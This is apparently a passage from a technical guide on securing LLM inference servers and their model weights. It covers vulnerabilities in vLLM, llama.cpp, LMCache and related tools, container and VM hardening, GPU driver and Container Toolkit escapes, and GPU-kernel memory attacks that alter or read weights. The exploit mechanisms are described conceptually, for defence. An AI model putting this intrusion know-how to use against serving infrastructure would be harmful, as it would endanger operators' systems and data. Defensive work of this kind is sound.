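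vuln.today's *Lmcache* lists four more flaws from the same day, these in LMCache's web-based management services, in versions up to 0.5.5. One let a stranger run Python scripts through an endpoint built to run them. Another revealed credentials from the environment of a management server that listened on all interfaces by default, so an operator who had kept the cache port private could still be exposed. The list shows a patch for the pickle flaw but none for these four, so LMCache's web ports should stay closed to other machines even after the upgrade.

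| Flaw | Affected software and feature | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-47277 | vLLM: PyNcclPipe cache transfer | 0.8.5 |
| CVE-2025-23254 | TensorRT-LLM: messages between processes | 0.18.2 |
| CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 | SGLang: media generation; separate encoders | 0.5.10 |
| CVE-2026-26220 | LightLLM up to 1.1.0: coordinator of split serving | none listed |
| CVE-2026-63767 | KTransformers up to 0.6.3: scheduler | commit def0f93 |
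| CVE-2026-76850 | LMDeploy from 0.9.2: split serving | 0.16.0 |
| CVE-2026-105192 | LMCache from 0.3.9: multiprocess mode | 0.5.6 |

Most of these flaws can be exploited only when an optional feature is on, usually one for spreading work over several machines. OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025) reports that vLLM also had a flaw in its support for Mooncake, a system for sharing KV caches. The example installation runs on one machine and needs none of these features, so it can leave them off, which removes most of the risk.

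### Checking the sender or changing the format

Developers have repaired such ports in two ways. The first, used in TensorRT-LLM, keeps pickle but adds an HMAC to each message, a code that a sender can compute only with a shared secret key. This blocks senders who lack the key and adds little overhead. But an attacker who takes over one process with the key can still run code in the others that share it.

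The developers of LMCache, LMDeploy and Max Server replaced pickle with data-only formats such as JSON or MessagePack, a compact binary format similar to JSON. A malicious message may still contain false values, but reading it doesn't call functions the sender chose. This is the better fix, and a login can be added too.

LMDeploy shows why a login alone may not be enough. Its engine checked each message's type only after unpickling it, according to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*. By then any hostile code had already run. LMCache had the same flaw. In LMDeploy, a web request could also name the machine the engine would connect to. HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* points out that encrypting and authenticating the connection would not have helped, because the engine would have authenticated itself to the attacker's machine. A firewall that blocks only incoming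 connections would not have stopped this connection either, so operators should restrict outgoing ones as well.

### llama.cpp's RPC server

llama.cpp doesn't use pickle for its network messages, but it has had memory errors there instead. Its RPC server accepts tensors and operations from another machine and runs them on the local GPU. In builds b11450 to b12657, the server skipped a bounds check when the destination of a copy was a tensor with no elements. According to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), an unauthenticated attacker could use this to write outside the intended memory and crash the server or run code.

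llama.cpp's developers released the fix, build b12658, on November 24, 2026, two days before the flaw became public. Nobody had reported attacks by the end of the month. As Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, notes, it was the third critical flaw in the RPC server in about five weeks. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) describes a less severe report from August about unchecked values in the tensors that the server receives. GitHub closed that report automatically because nobody had responded to it.

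llama.cpp's own documentation calls the RPC server "fragile and insecure" and warns against running it on an open network. Given this record, an operator with private weights should probably not run it at all. Someone who needs several machines to fit a model can put them on a network of their own, but any one of those machines could then attack the others.

### Media, embeddings and web addresses

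Closing the internal ports does not protect the public API, which has to accept requests from clients. Ordinary text is fairly simple to process, but images, audio and video are much harder to process safely because the engine passes them to large decoding libraries, often written in C, with a long history of memory errors.

CVE-2026-22778 let attackers run code on a vLLM server by combining two flaws. When a client sent an invalid image, vLLM returned the decoder's full error message, which contained a memory address. Operating systems load programs at random addresses to make memory locations hard to predict, and the leaked address cut the possibilities from about four billion to about eight. The attacker could then exploit a heap overflow in the video decoder that vLLM used through the OpenCV library. Only installations that served a video model were exposed to the whole attack. vLLM 0.14.1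 fixed the vulnerability.

vLLM's API server does this decoding, so the attacker's code would start there and not in a GPU worker. In a standard installation that is little comfort, since the API server can read the weight files too.

Clients can also send *prompt embeddings*, the vectors that a model would normally compute from text, as serialized PyTorch tensors. vLLM loaded them in the weights-only mode, but PyTorch 2.8 had stopped checking the consistency of *sparse* tensors by default. A sparse tensor lists only its nonzero numbers and their positions. If a position lay outside the tensor's declared shape, vLLM wrote outside the tensor's memory when it expanded the list into a full grid. This could crash the server and might let an attacker run code (CVE-2025-62164). vLLM 0.11.1 fixed the flaw.

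Even a consistent sparse tensor can be too large once expanded. Suppose a tensor declares 10 million rows of 8,192 two-byte numbers but lists only one of those numbers. It fits in a few hundred bytes but takes up 164 GB once the engine writes out all the zeros. vLLM now calculates the full size before expanding such a tensor and rejects anything over 2 GiB by default.

A client may send the web address of an image instead of the image itself. The engine then sends a request to that address from inside the operator's network, where it may reach services that the client cannot. Exploiting this is called *server-side request forgery*. A common target is 169.254.169.254, the address from which programs on many cloud machines obtain credentials. Even if the client never sees the response, the request may trigger an action on an internal service.

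vLLM can limit downloads to a list of permitted domains and refuse redirects, which might otherwise lead from a permitted domain to an internal address. But this check has failed before. In CVE-2026-24779, vLLM used one Python library to check an address and another to fetch it, and the two interpreted backslashes differently. An attacker could write an address that looked permitted to one library and led somewhere else in the other. A firewall that blocks the engine's outgoing connections doesn't depend on such details.

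Some requests only crash the server or exhaust its memory. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, reports that clients could use up a server's memory through Nemotron-VL, a family of models that take images as well as text. According to The Hacker News, a malformed `cache_salt`, a field that separates users' caches, could crash vLLM engines connected to LMCache's multiprocess server until version 0.30.0. Faisal says that llama.cpp's handling of output grammars could hang the server and exhaust its memory until build b12604. These flaws don't expose the weights, but they are a reason to let the engine restart automatically and to limit how many requests one client can send.

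### A procedure for the example installation

In the example installation, the harness is the engine's only legitimate client, so the operator can block almost all other access. The operator puts a proxy between the two with a list of permitted paths. For a chat service, the harness may need only `/v1/chat/completions`, and the monitoring system `/health`. The proxy rejects every other path, including any that a later version of vLLM adds. This is safer than a list of forbidden paths, which the operator would have to update with each release. The API key is still useful behind the proxy as a second check.

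The proxy can also inspect the body of each request. If the harness never sends embeddings, adapter names or links to media, the proxy should reject requests that contain them. If the service has to accept images from the web, a separate program can download them and pass the data to the engine inside the request. That program still needs protection against request forgery, but it holds no weights and can run on another network. The extra processing takes a small fraction of the time the model needs to answer.

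The gateway that users connect to needs its own protection. Wiz, a cloud security company, scanned roughly 3,000 public installations of LiteLLM, a popular gateway for language models. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Wiz also found a way to bypass the login in one of LiteLLM's interfaces, and a feature that could let a logged-in attacker run code as root. An operator should therefore keep the gateway on a different machine from the weights, or at least in a different virtual machine, and let it connect only to the harness.

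Engine processes need a network that nothing else can join. On a single machine, the operator can run the engine in a container with its own network and open only the API port to the proxy. Docker's host networking mode removes this separation. Containers on the same Docker network can normally reach each other's ports, even unpublished ones, so the code sandbox must be on a different network from the engine.

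If the engine runs on several machines, the operator sets `VLLM_HOST_IP` to an address on the private network and allows traffic on the internal ports only between those machines. vLLM doesn't encrypt this traffic, which includes users' text in processed form. If other people have access to the cables or switches, the operator needs to encrypt the traffic between machines, for example with IPsec, and measure how much this slows the transfer of KV caches.

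The operator then turns off what the service doesn't use: development mode, profiling, the gRPC port, prompt embeddings, runtime adapter loading, and the demo tools. Turning off a feature also protects against undiscovered flaws in it. vLLM has size limits for the features that remain.

| vLLM setting | Default | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| `VLLM_MAX_MEDIA_DOWNLOAD_SIZE_MB` | 256 MB | one downloaded file |
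| `VLLM_MAX_IMAGE_PIXELS` | about 179 million | pixels in one decoded image |
| `VLLM_MAX_AUDIO_DECODE_DURATION_S` | 600 seconds | length of one recording |
| `VLLM_MAX_AUDIO_DECODE_BYTES` | 256 MiB | one recording after decoding |
| `VLLM_MAX_EMBED_DECODE_BYTES` | 2 GiB | one embedding after expansion |
| `VLLM_MAX_N_SEQUENCES` | 16,384 | answers generated for one request |

Audio has a limit on bytes as well as on length because a false sample rate in the file can make a long recording look short. The default limit of 16,384 answers per request is far too high for a public service, and vLLM's developers suggest 64 or 128. The default media limits are also high. A decoded image at the pixel limit takes up about 680 MB, so fifty at once need 34 GB of memory. The operator should lower the limits to what real users send and have the proxy cap simultaneous requests.

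These measures reduce the number of machines that can attack the engine, but the harness and the proxy still need access to it. An attacker who takes over either one can exploit any unpatched flaw in the engine's API. The operator therefore has to keep installing updates for the engine and its media libraries, and should do so quickly because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs.

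## Confining the engine process on its host

An attacker who gets past the proxy and exploits an unpatched flaw to run code in a GPU worker can read the weights, because the worker process has access to them. Confining the process can't prevent this, but it can stop the attacker from sending the weights out, reaching other models or credentials on the machine, switching off the operator's logs, or returning after a restart.

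### Five layers around the engine

An engine doesn't need root, but many container images start their programs as root. With Docker's default settings, root inside a container is also root on the host, so only the container's other restrictions limit an intruder. Senges (2026), in *Deep-dive into the deployment of an on-premise low-privileged LLM server*, describes how the security company Synacktiv avoids this on its in-house llama.cpp server. Podman, a container program that can run without root, starts the server as user 1000 inside the container, and Linux maps this to user 101000 on the host. Nobody else uses that account, so an attacker who escapes the container has very few rights on the host.

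A read-only file system protects the engine's program as well as the model files, so a restart brings back a clean copy. Only the cache of compiled GPU kernels has to stay writable. Emptying the cache before each start removes anything an intruder has planted there, but the engine then has to compile its kernels again. Restoring a copy of the cache saved from a trusted run is faster.

Linux divides root's powers into about 40 *capabilities*, such as the right to configure networks. An engine on a single machine can run without any of them, which prevents it from exploiting many flaws in the operating-system kernel. Intruder's *CVE-2026-53266* (2026), for example, describes a memory error with a known exploit. Triggering it requires setting `ebtables` rules, which filter traffic on a network bridge, and only a process with the CAP_NET_ADMIN capability can set them. But some systems let any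 user create a *user namespace*, a private set of accounts in which that user counts as root and regains capabilities, so the operator must also block user namespaces.

Linux's *system-call filter*, seccomp, rejects any system call that the operator has not allowed. Linux offers programs several hundred of these calls, but an engine needs only a small part of the operating-system kernel. Ubuntu's *USN-8748-1* (2026) lists fixes in 15 parts of the Linux version for NVIDIA systems, including two cluster file systems and several rarely used network protocols. Intruder's *CVE-2026-43502* (2026) describes a flaw in RDS, a protocol for clusters, that any local user could exploit. The flaw entered Linux in 2018, and a working exploit appeared in September 2026, four months after the fix. A filter that allows only the few kinds of network socket an engine uses would block this exploit even on an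 unpatched machine.

The last layer is to give the engine no network at all. Synacktiv runs the llama.cpp server in a container without a network, and the server listens on a *Unix socket*, a special file through which programs on the same machine exchange data. A proxy outside the container passes on requests for a short list of permitted paths. vLLM can listen on a Unix socket too. Without a network, any port that PyTorch opens on all interfaces can be reached only from inside the container. An intruder can still smuggle data out in replies to clients, and only a limit on outgoing data can slow this.

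### Privileged containers

Deployment guides often recommend running the engine's container with Docker's `--privileged` option or the `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` capability, usually to make fast network cards, GPU profiling or a shared file system work. Either setting can undo most of the layers described above.

The `--privileged` option restores every capability, turns off the system-call filter, and gives the container access to all the host's devices, including its disks. If the engine also runs as the host's root, an attacker who takes it over practically controls the host. Granting only CAP_SYS_ADMIN is less drastic, but it allows so many operations, including mounting file systems, that it comes close to full root access.

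An engine can use a GPU without CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a Linux privilege that allows many administrative operations. Senges gives llama.cpp access to its GPU through a few device files and denies it CAP_SYS_ADMIN with AppArmor, a part of Linux that limits what a program can access and logs refused attempts. An engine that uses InfiniBand, a fast network between machines, may also need the network card's device files and permission to lock memory, which the operator can grant individually. Profiling is best done on a test machine without private weights.

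### A large driver behind a few device files

GPU access weakens the remaining layers because the engine has to send commands to the GPU driver, which runs inside the operating-system kernel. On a machine with NVIDIA GPUs, the engine's container gets one *device file* for each GPU, such as `/dev/nvidia0`. It also gets `/dev/nvidiactl`, for finding GPUs and requesting access to them, and `/dev/nvidia-uvm`, for managing memory across the CPU and GPUs. The engine opens these files and sends commands through the `ioctl` system call.

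Edera's *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* reports that the GPU driver accepts hundreds of commands and that no specification exists to audit them against. A system-call filter can allow or forbid a command by its number, but it can't read the data that many commands pass by pointer. If the driver mishandles a value in that data, the filter can't tell an attack from normal use.

NVIDIA publishes the source code for a version of its GPU driver modules that Synacktiv uses. The GPU's firmware and important driver libraries outside the operating-system kernel remain closed. Edera, which sells a product for isolating GPU drivers, overstates how closed the driver is when it calls all its modules closed source.

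NVIDIA regularly fixes serious flaws in this driver. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* describes one in which an attacker could make the Linux driver use memory it had already freed, and possibly run code or gain higher privileges. According to cve.yack.one's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026), the attacker only needs to run a low-privilege program on the machine. An intruder in a well-confined engine can already do this.

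That flaw was the worst of 14 in a single update, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. NVIDIA's bulletin of September 30, 2026 listed 114 flaws. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counts 98 in the driver for Windows and Linux, 63 of them rated "high", and the rest in NVIDIA's vGPU software, which divides one GPU among several virtual machines. More thorough searching probably explains much of the increase, since a mature driver is unlikely to get so much worse in a few months. The worst of the 114 scored 9.9 out of 10 and was in the Linux vGPU manager, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026). An operator who gives each virtual machine whole GPUs doesn't need that manager.

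Senges found several ways to reduce access to the driver. By default, every user on the machine can open the GPU device files. Synacktiv's configuration restricts each file to the accounts that need it, so an engine assigned the first GPU can't open the second GPU's file. It also stops Linux from loading the driver modules for displays and for direct transfers between GPUs and network cards.

The file `/dev/nvidia-uvm` is harder to restrict because all GPUs share it. CUDA, NVIDIA's standard software for GPU computing, can't start without the module behind the file, even if the engine never uses the memory sharing that the module provides. Senges avoided the file by running llama.cpp through Vulkan, a graphics and computing interface that many manufacturers support. In tests with a 120-billion-parameter model, Vulkan was only slightly slower than CUDA, by 2% to 9% at reading prompts and 0.2%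 at generating text. But vLLM doesn't support Vulkan, so the example installation has to keep the file.

### Escapes through the Container Toolkit

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit adds the GPU's device files and driver libraries to a container as it starts. It runs on the host with high privileges but must process files from the container image, whose author may be hostile.

CVE-2024-0132 let an attacker change something after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, a specially made container image could use this flaw to gain access to the host's file system. The flaw affected the toolkit's default configuration, but not containers that received their GPUs through CDI, a standard format for listing a container's devices. Synacktiv's server uses CDI.

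CVE-2025-23266 was a flaw in the toolkit's hooks, small programs that run while a container starts. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) reports that an attacker could use it to escape the container and potentially become root on the host. Operators who couldn't update immediately could disable the responsible hook, `enable-cuda-compat`. Dataconomy's *A critical flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit allows AI container escapes* (2025) notes that the host didn't need to be reachable from the internet, since an attacker could plant a malicious image in the supply chain.

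Both flaws take effect while a container starts, so they help the author of a malicious image more than someone who has broken into a running engine. An operator who builds the engine's image and starts it by its hash avoids most of this risk.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54722* (2026) lists another check-then-use flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2026-24260, which became public in July 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no workaround, so operators have to install version 1.19.1. Fixes can also take a long time to reach users. Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260216175* (2026) records a February 2026 SUSE Linux update for the 2024 flaw. Operators should therefore check the installed version, even if the Linux distribution reports no missing updates.

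### Three enclosures compared

With an ordinary container, a flaw in either the shared operating-system kernel or the GPU driver may give an intruder the whole machine.

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts another program between the engine and the host. When the engine makes a system call, a process called the Sentry answers it, using gVisor's own versions of Linux functions. The Sentry makes calls to the host when it needs to, but a strict filter limits which ones. As gVisor's *GPU Support* explains, this protects the host from CVE-2022-0185, a Linux flaw that attackers reached through calls for creating namespaces, because the engine never makes those calls to the host.

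gVisor handles GPU commands differently because it doesn't reimplement NVIDIA's driver. It copies the data for each command, adjusts pointers and file references where necessary, and forwards the command to the host's driver. It forwards only commands on a list, which its developers compiled by running many GPU programs and recording the commands they used. This blocks attacks through any other command, but gVisor offers little protection if the driver mishandles a permitted one. Its developers say that operators must keep the driver up to date "with or without gVisor".

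gVisor can also make those updates harder. NVIDIA may change the layout of commands between driver versions, so each gVisor release supports only certain versions. An operator who needs an urgent driver fix may have to wait for gVisor to support it. Support for Kubernetes is limited too, and gVisor guarantees it only on Google's own service.

A virtual machine has its own operating-system kernel and GPU driver. The host can assign it a whole GPU, and a hardware unit called the IOMMU keeps that GPU from accessing memory outside the virtual machine. An intruder who exploits the driver gains control of the virtual machine but not the host. Escaping would take another flaw, either in the *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines, or in the host's code for their disks and network cards.

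| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Virtual machine with whole GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the host | operating-system kernel, GPU driver | GPU driver, some system calls | hypervisor, code for virtual devices |
| Path to the GPU | the host's driver | selected commands to the host's driver | its own driver |
| A driver flaw may expose | the host | the host | the virtual machine |
| Slowdown | almost none | "negligible", but no figures | some, according to Senges, but no figures |
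| Known escapes | Linux, driver and Container Toolkit flaws | flaws in forwarded commands | CVE-2026-99999, CVE-2026-99312 |

### Two escapes from virtual machines

PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) was one of two serious escapes that researchers disclosed in the autumn of 2026. A virtual machine sent malformed network packets that the host's Linux kernel mishandled, and each packet could return about 32 bytes of the host's memory. Reading a gigabyte would therefore take around 31 million packets. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a demonstration on the live sandboxes of Vercel, a cloud company. The researcher also took full control of the host on test machines configured like Vercel's. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the main reasoning for this research under human direction.

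CVE-2026-99312 was a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. KVM keeps a table that translates a virtual machine's memory addresses into the host's. After a certain kind of reset, a pointer still led to an old table whose memory KVM had already released. Once the host reused that memory, an attacker could fill it with a false table that pointed anywhere in the host's memory. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers read roughly 127 GB from a DigitalOcean server this way and also changed the host's memory on a machine of their own. A 2022 fix for another flaw had introduced the bug.

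An engine doesn't need the features that the two escapes relied on. The KVM flaw affected only AMD hosts with *nested virtualization*, which lets a virtual machine run other virtual machines inside it. PwnEscape required a way to send network packets, but an engine that receives requests through a Unix socket or something similar needs no network card. A virtual machine that runs arbitrary programs for customers sometimes needs these features.

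Both flaws could also expose an engine to other workloads on its host. Weights pass through the host's main memory while the engine loads them, and copies may stay there. If a sandbox for model-written code runs on the same host, code that escapes the sandbox could read those copies, however well the operator has confined the engine. The engine and the sandbox should therefore run on different machines.

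### The rule of two

Under their "rule of two", Chrome's developers let new browser code have at most two of these properties: it handles untrusted input, it is written in an unsafe language such as C or C++, and it runs with high privileges. They assume that large C and C++ programs will always have some memory errors, and they want to keep attackers from reaching those errors in a process where they would do great harm.

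llama.cpp's server breaks the rule in a default installation that serves strangers. It parses their requests in C++, in a process that holds the weights and can send commands to the GPU driver. vLLM is mainly written in Python, but it relies on image decoders and other libraries in C and C++, so it breaks the rule too.

Rewriting all this code in a safe language would take years. Operators can more easily reduce the untrusted input the engine handles by having a separate front end that holds no weights process text and images. vLLM's split between front end and engine allows this for text. The engine still has to process the resulting tokens, so some risk remains. The other option is to lower the engine's privileges with the layers described above.

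When the engine runs in an ordinary container, the GPU driver also breaks the rule, because it is a large C program that has full privileges on the host and takes commands from an engine that an attacker may control. Moving the engine into a virtual machine limits the driver's privileges to that virtual machine, though the driver's code stays the same.

KVM and a few virtual devices expose a much smaller attack surface than all of Linux plus a GPU driver with hundreds of commands. A virtual machine can also omit I/O features the engine doesn't use, such as a network card, but a container that uses a GPU has to include the GPU driver. Under a strict reading, the hypervisor still breaks the rule, since KVM is also privileged C code that handles input from a possibly hostile machine.

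### The costs of a virtual machine

Senges considers virtual machines a stronger barrier than containers, but says Synacktiv chose containers because virtual machines are slower, are more complicated to manage and make upgrades laborious. Synacktiv's service was also relatively safe because its users were in-house, its network was isolated, each project had a separate GPU, and it used no agents or tools.

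Running a serving engine in a virtual machine probably slows it only slightly. Most of the work happens on the GPU, which the virtual machine's driver controls directly, and cloud companies routinely rent out GPUs in virtual machines. An operator can measure the slowdown by running the same model and requests with and without the virtual machine. The management drawbacks are more certain. The operator has to update a second operating system and reserve memory in advance, and can't easily lend an idle GPU to another container.

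Other designs separate the driver from the program that uses it. Edera runs the driver in its own virtual machine and forwards GPU commands to it from the containers. This protects the host and other customers, but an attacker who takes over the driver can still read the data of the customer it serves, which here would include the weights. Metzger, Markettos and colleagues (2025) moved a GPU driver out of the operating-system kernel into an ordinary process, which slowed GPU computing by 48.2% in the worst case. With CHERI, an experimental processor design that isolates parts of a program from one another, the slowdown was 6% on average and 36.6% at worst. The slowdown varies greatly between programs, and these tests don't show how large it would be for a language model.

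In the reference layout that Radway and colleagues describe, model-written code runs in gVisor or a small virtual machine, but the engine, which holds the weights, runs in an ordinary container. The weaker isolation for the engine is understandable because a sandbox without a GPU is much easier to isolate, but an operator with valuable weights should put the engine in a virtual machine too.

The example installation is well suited to this because a single copy of the model uses all eight GPUs and no other program needs them. A machine rented from a cloud company may already be a virtual machine, in which case the operator only has to keep the harness, the proxy and the code sandbox off it.

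### A hardened configuration for the example node

The configuration below runs the engine in a Podman container inside a virtual machine. Lines that begin with two hyphens are Podman options, except the last, which is a vLLM option.

| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| Virtual machine: all eight GPUs | keeps the engine's GPU driver off the host |
| Virtual machine: nested virtualization off | removes the feature behind CVE-2026-99312 |
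| Virtual machine: vsock, no network card | leaves one direct channel to the host for requests |
| Virtual machine: model on a read-only disk | stops even the virtual machine's root from changing the weights |
| `--user=1000:1000 --userns=keep-id` | runs the engine under an account with few rights |
| `--read-only` | protects the engine's program and libraries |
| `--volume=/srv/model:/model:ro` | lets the engine read the model but not change it |
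| `--volume=/srv/cache:/cache` | holds compiled GPU kernels; the operator resets it before each start |
| `--tmpfs=/tmp` | keeps temporary files in memory, so they disappear at shutdown |
| `--cap-drop=all` | removes every capability |
| `--security-opt=no-new-privileges` | stops programs from gaining rights when they start others |
| `--security-opt=seccomp=engine.json` | applies the operator's system-call filter |
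| `--network=none` | blocks all connections in and out |
| `--shm-size=16g` | gives the engine's processes their own shared memory |
| `--device=nvidia.com/gpu=all` | adds the GPU device files through CDI |
| `--volume=/srv/socket:/run/engine` | provides a folder for the Unix socket |
| `--uds=/run/engine/api.sock` | makes vLLM listen on that socket |

The proxy runs outside the virtual machine and reaches the engine over vsock, a channel between a virtual machine and its host that needs no network card. A small program in the virtual machine connects vsock to the Unix socket. The operator's logs and egress limit also belong outside, where an intruder with full control of the virtual machine can't change them.

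The container is still useful inside the virtual machine. Without it, an attacker who has compromised the engine might become root there much more easily, and could then load altered driver modules or attack the hypervisor through any feature available to root.

Some lines need testing with the actual model. vLLM and its libraries write compiled code to several folders by default, so the operator has to redirect all of these writes to `/cache`. An overly strict system-call filter may not stop the engine until it uses a rare feature. The operator can start with Podman's default filter, block user namespaces and unusual sockets, and tighten it further after running realistic requests. The 16 GB of shared memory is a starting value. It replaces the common `--ipc=host` option, which would let the container use the shared memory of other processes on the host.

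If a virtual machine isn't practical, the operator can use the same Podman lines directly on the host. The device-file permissions and blocked driver modules from Synacktiv's setup then matter more, and the machine should run nothing else of value. The operator can also stop Linux from loading new modules after start-up, provided the GPU driver's modules are already loaded.

Linux and the hypervisor on the host, the GPU driver in the virtual machine, and the Container Toolkit then need prompt updates. Replacing the driver means stopping the engine and reloading the weights. An operator with only one such node has to schedule an interruption for each fix and may be tempted to put it off.

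## What GPU kernels can do to weights in memory

The protections in the previous section limit what an intruder can do from inside the engine's process, but they don't protect the weights from the GPU kernels that the process launches. A faulty kernel can overwrite weights, and a malicious one can copy them without exploiting any flaw.

### One address space for everything

Like a CPU, a GPU works with *virtual addresses*, which a *page table* translates into physical addresses. An NVIDIA GPU has one page table for each running GPU program, as Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024) explain in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*. All the GPU kernels that a GPU worker launches therefore share one set of virtual addresses. They can't normally reach the GPU memory of another process, which has its own page table.

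Most of a GPU's memory is *global memory*, which holds the weights, the KV cache and buffers for intermediate results. Any thread of any GPU kernel in the process can read or write a global buffer until the process frees it. Each thread also has its own *local memory*, and each group of threads has a little *shared memory*. Local memory is on the same chips as global memory, and Guo and colleagues found that a thread that uses the wrong global address can read or change another thread's local data.

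Weights are easier to find than most data. According to *CloakLM* (2026), an engine loads them once, keeps them in GPU memory while it runs, and never changes them during normal use. They lie in large contiguous regions, in the order the engine loaded them. If a model with 140 GB of weights runs on eight GPUs with 80 GB each, every GPU holds 17.5 GB of weights. The KV cache and working buffers take up most of the remaining memory.

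### A write that lands in the weights

Suppose a working buffer holds 4,096 two-byte numbers, which take up 8,192 bytes, and a block of weights begins directly after it. NVIDIA's allocator starts each block at a multiple of at least 256 bytes, and 8,192 is a multiple of 256, so the two need no gap between them.

The buffer's valid indices run from 0 to 4,095, but a GPU kernel with a missing check writes to index 5,000. That position is 5,000 × 2 = 10,000 bytes from the start of the buffer, and

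10,000 − 8,192 = 1,808 bytes, or 904 elements,

into the weights. If the first weight matrix has 4,096 columns, the write replaces the number in its first row at column 904, counting from zero.

If a GPU kernel writes past the end of its buffer and into the weights, the GPU stores the number as long as the address maps to a valid, writable page. The GPU doesn't check where the buffer ends, so it reports no error, and the kernel's own output may be correct. But every later request uses the changed weight until someone reloads the model. The same write into the KV cache would affect only the conversations that use that part of it. One slightly wrong weight among billions would probably go unnoticed, but an invalid number could spread through the calculations and spoil every reply.

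A read at index 5,000 would bring a weight into the calculation instead. One line that skips every index from 4,096 upward prevents both errors, but programmers have to include such a check wherever an index could be too large.

### Could the weights be read-only?

The hardware could prevent the stray write, because NVIDIA's page tables have a read-only bit for each page. When Guo and colleagues set this bit while a program was running, the GPU blocked all changes to that page. But the driver had left the bit unset on the pages they examined, even on those that contained the GPU kernels' instructions. The page tables also have no bit to stop the GPU from running data as code, whereas most CPU systems don't let a page be both writable and executable.

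Programs can also request permissions through the CUDA driver. Docs.rs' *Enum cust_raw::CUmemAccess_flags* lists three access modes: none, read, and read-write. NVIDIA's *7.60. CUmemAccessDesc_v1 Struct Reference* describes the structure a program uses to specify the mode and the location it applies to. An engine's developers could use this interface to make the weights read-only after loading them. They would have to test whether their GPU and driver enforce the setting, by confirming that a write to a protected page fails.

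vLLM's security guide mentions no such protection, and adding it would take some work. Permissions apply to whole pages, but PyTorch requests large blocks of GPU memory and divides them among tensors, so weights and working buffers may share a page. The engine would have to keep the weights on separate pages. It would also have to lift the protection during live weight updates.

Making the weights read-only should barely slow the GPU, because it looks up each page's entry anyway. This would prevent the accident in the example, but kernels could still read the weights, and an attacker who controls the GPU worker could ask the driver to make the pages writable again.

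### Attacks through memory errors

Miele (2015), in *Buffer overflow vulnerabilities in CUDA*, showed that writing past the end of a buffer could make a GPU program call the wrong function. But attempts to run injected code failed, and Miele concluded that GPUs kept code and data in separate address spaces.

Guo and colleagues overturned that conclusion for newer hardware. They tested five NVIDIA GPUs from four generations, from the V100 to the RTX 4090, and found that an overflow could make all of them run data as code. An attacker could also reuse code from an NVIDIA library present in every CUDA program.

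In their demonstration, a remote user sent a malicious input to an image classifier and changed the weights in its first layer. Replacing a tenth of those weights with large numbers reduced one model's accuracy from 93.64% to 0.09%. When the researchers couldn't choose the new values, overwriting the whole layer only reduced the same model's accuracy to 88.54%. They also attacked three small language models, whose accuracy fell to the level of random guessing when the researchers chose the values. When they couldn't choose them, the largest model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 42.0% to 35.0%.

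These attacks required a GPU kernel with a suitable bug, a user who could control the size of the input, and an attacker who knew where the weights were. The researchers planted the bug themselves because they hadn't found any in the frameworks. The test machine used NVIDIA's vGPU software, which left the addresses predictable. Address randomization works without vGPU, but the NVIDIA library still stayed at a fixed address.

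*WARPGUARD* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) classified 125 compiled GPU programs and found that 86 had no return or indirect jump an attacker could misuse. Compilers often copy a function's code into the place that calls it, so there is no return address to overwrite. Without these returns and jumps, injected code is harder to run, but a stray write can still reach the weights.

In *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda*, Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert (2025) also studied the reuse of existing code on NVIDIA GPUs and called for protections designed for those GPUs.

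### From the GPU into the host process

A GPU kernel can't open a file or a network connection, so an attacker who controls only GPU kernels can read the weights but has few ways to send them anywhere except through the model's replies. *Heterogeneous Memory Management* (HMM) can remove this limit because it lets GPU kernels use the ordinary main memory of the process that launched them. Its purpose is to save programmers from copying data between main memory and GPU memory.

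In *GHost in the Shell*, Roh, Choi and colleagues used HMM to exploit a vulnerable GPU kernel and take full control of the host process. The attacker's code on the GPU first determined the process's memory layout, then changed data in that memory so that the process ran the attacker's commands. The researchers tested this with PyTorch on a desktop GPU and, as in the 2024 work, planted the vulnerable kernel themselves.

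The other condition is common. NVIDIA's open-source driver has enabled HMM by default since version 535 on machines with CUDA 12.2 and a recent enough version of Linux, so a program can be vulnerable even if its developers never intended to use HMM.

In the example installation, a successful attack would give the intruder the rights of a GPU worker. The container and virtual machine from the previous section would still separate the intruder from the host. In llama.cpp's default mode, the intruder would control the whole server.

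Roh and colleagues also built a defence, SHELL, which lets the GPU reach only the main memory that a program deliberately shares with it. SHELL slowed a climate-data program by 0.9%, but it requires a modified compiler and driver. With SHELL, the attacker's code could still run on the GPU and therefore change the weights.

It is simpler to turn HMM off with the `uvm_disable_hmm` option in the driver's memory module. vLLM copies its weights to the GPU explicitly, so it probably doesn't need HMM, but an operator should test the engine with realistic requests afterward. With HMM off, GPU kernels can still reach *pinned* memory, the parts of main memory that a program reserves for exchanging data with the GPU.

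### Finding the bugs

Both teams planted their bugs, so the practical risk depends on how often real GPU kernels have such bugs. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier study of 175 GPU programs that found 13 buffer overflows in seven of them. Those were mostly benchmark programs, but widely used frameworks have memory errors too.

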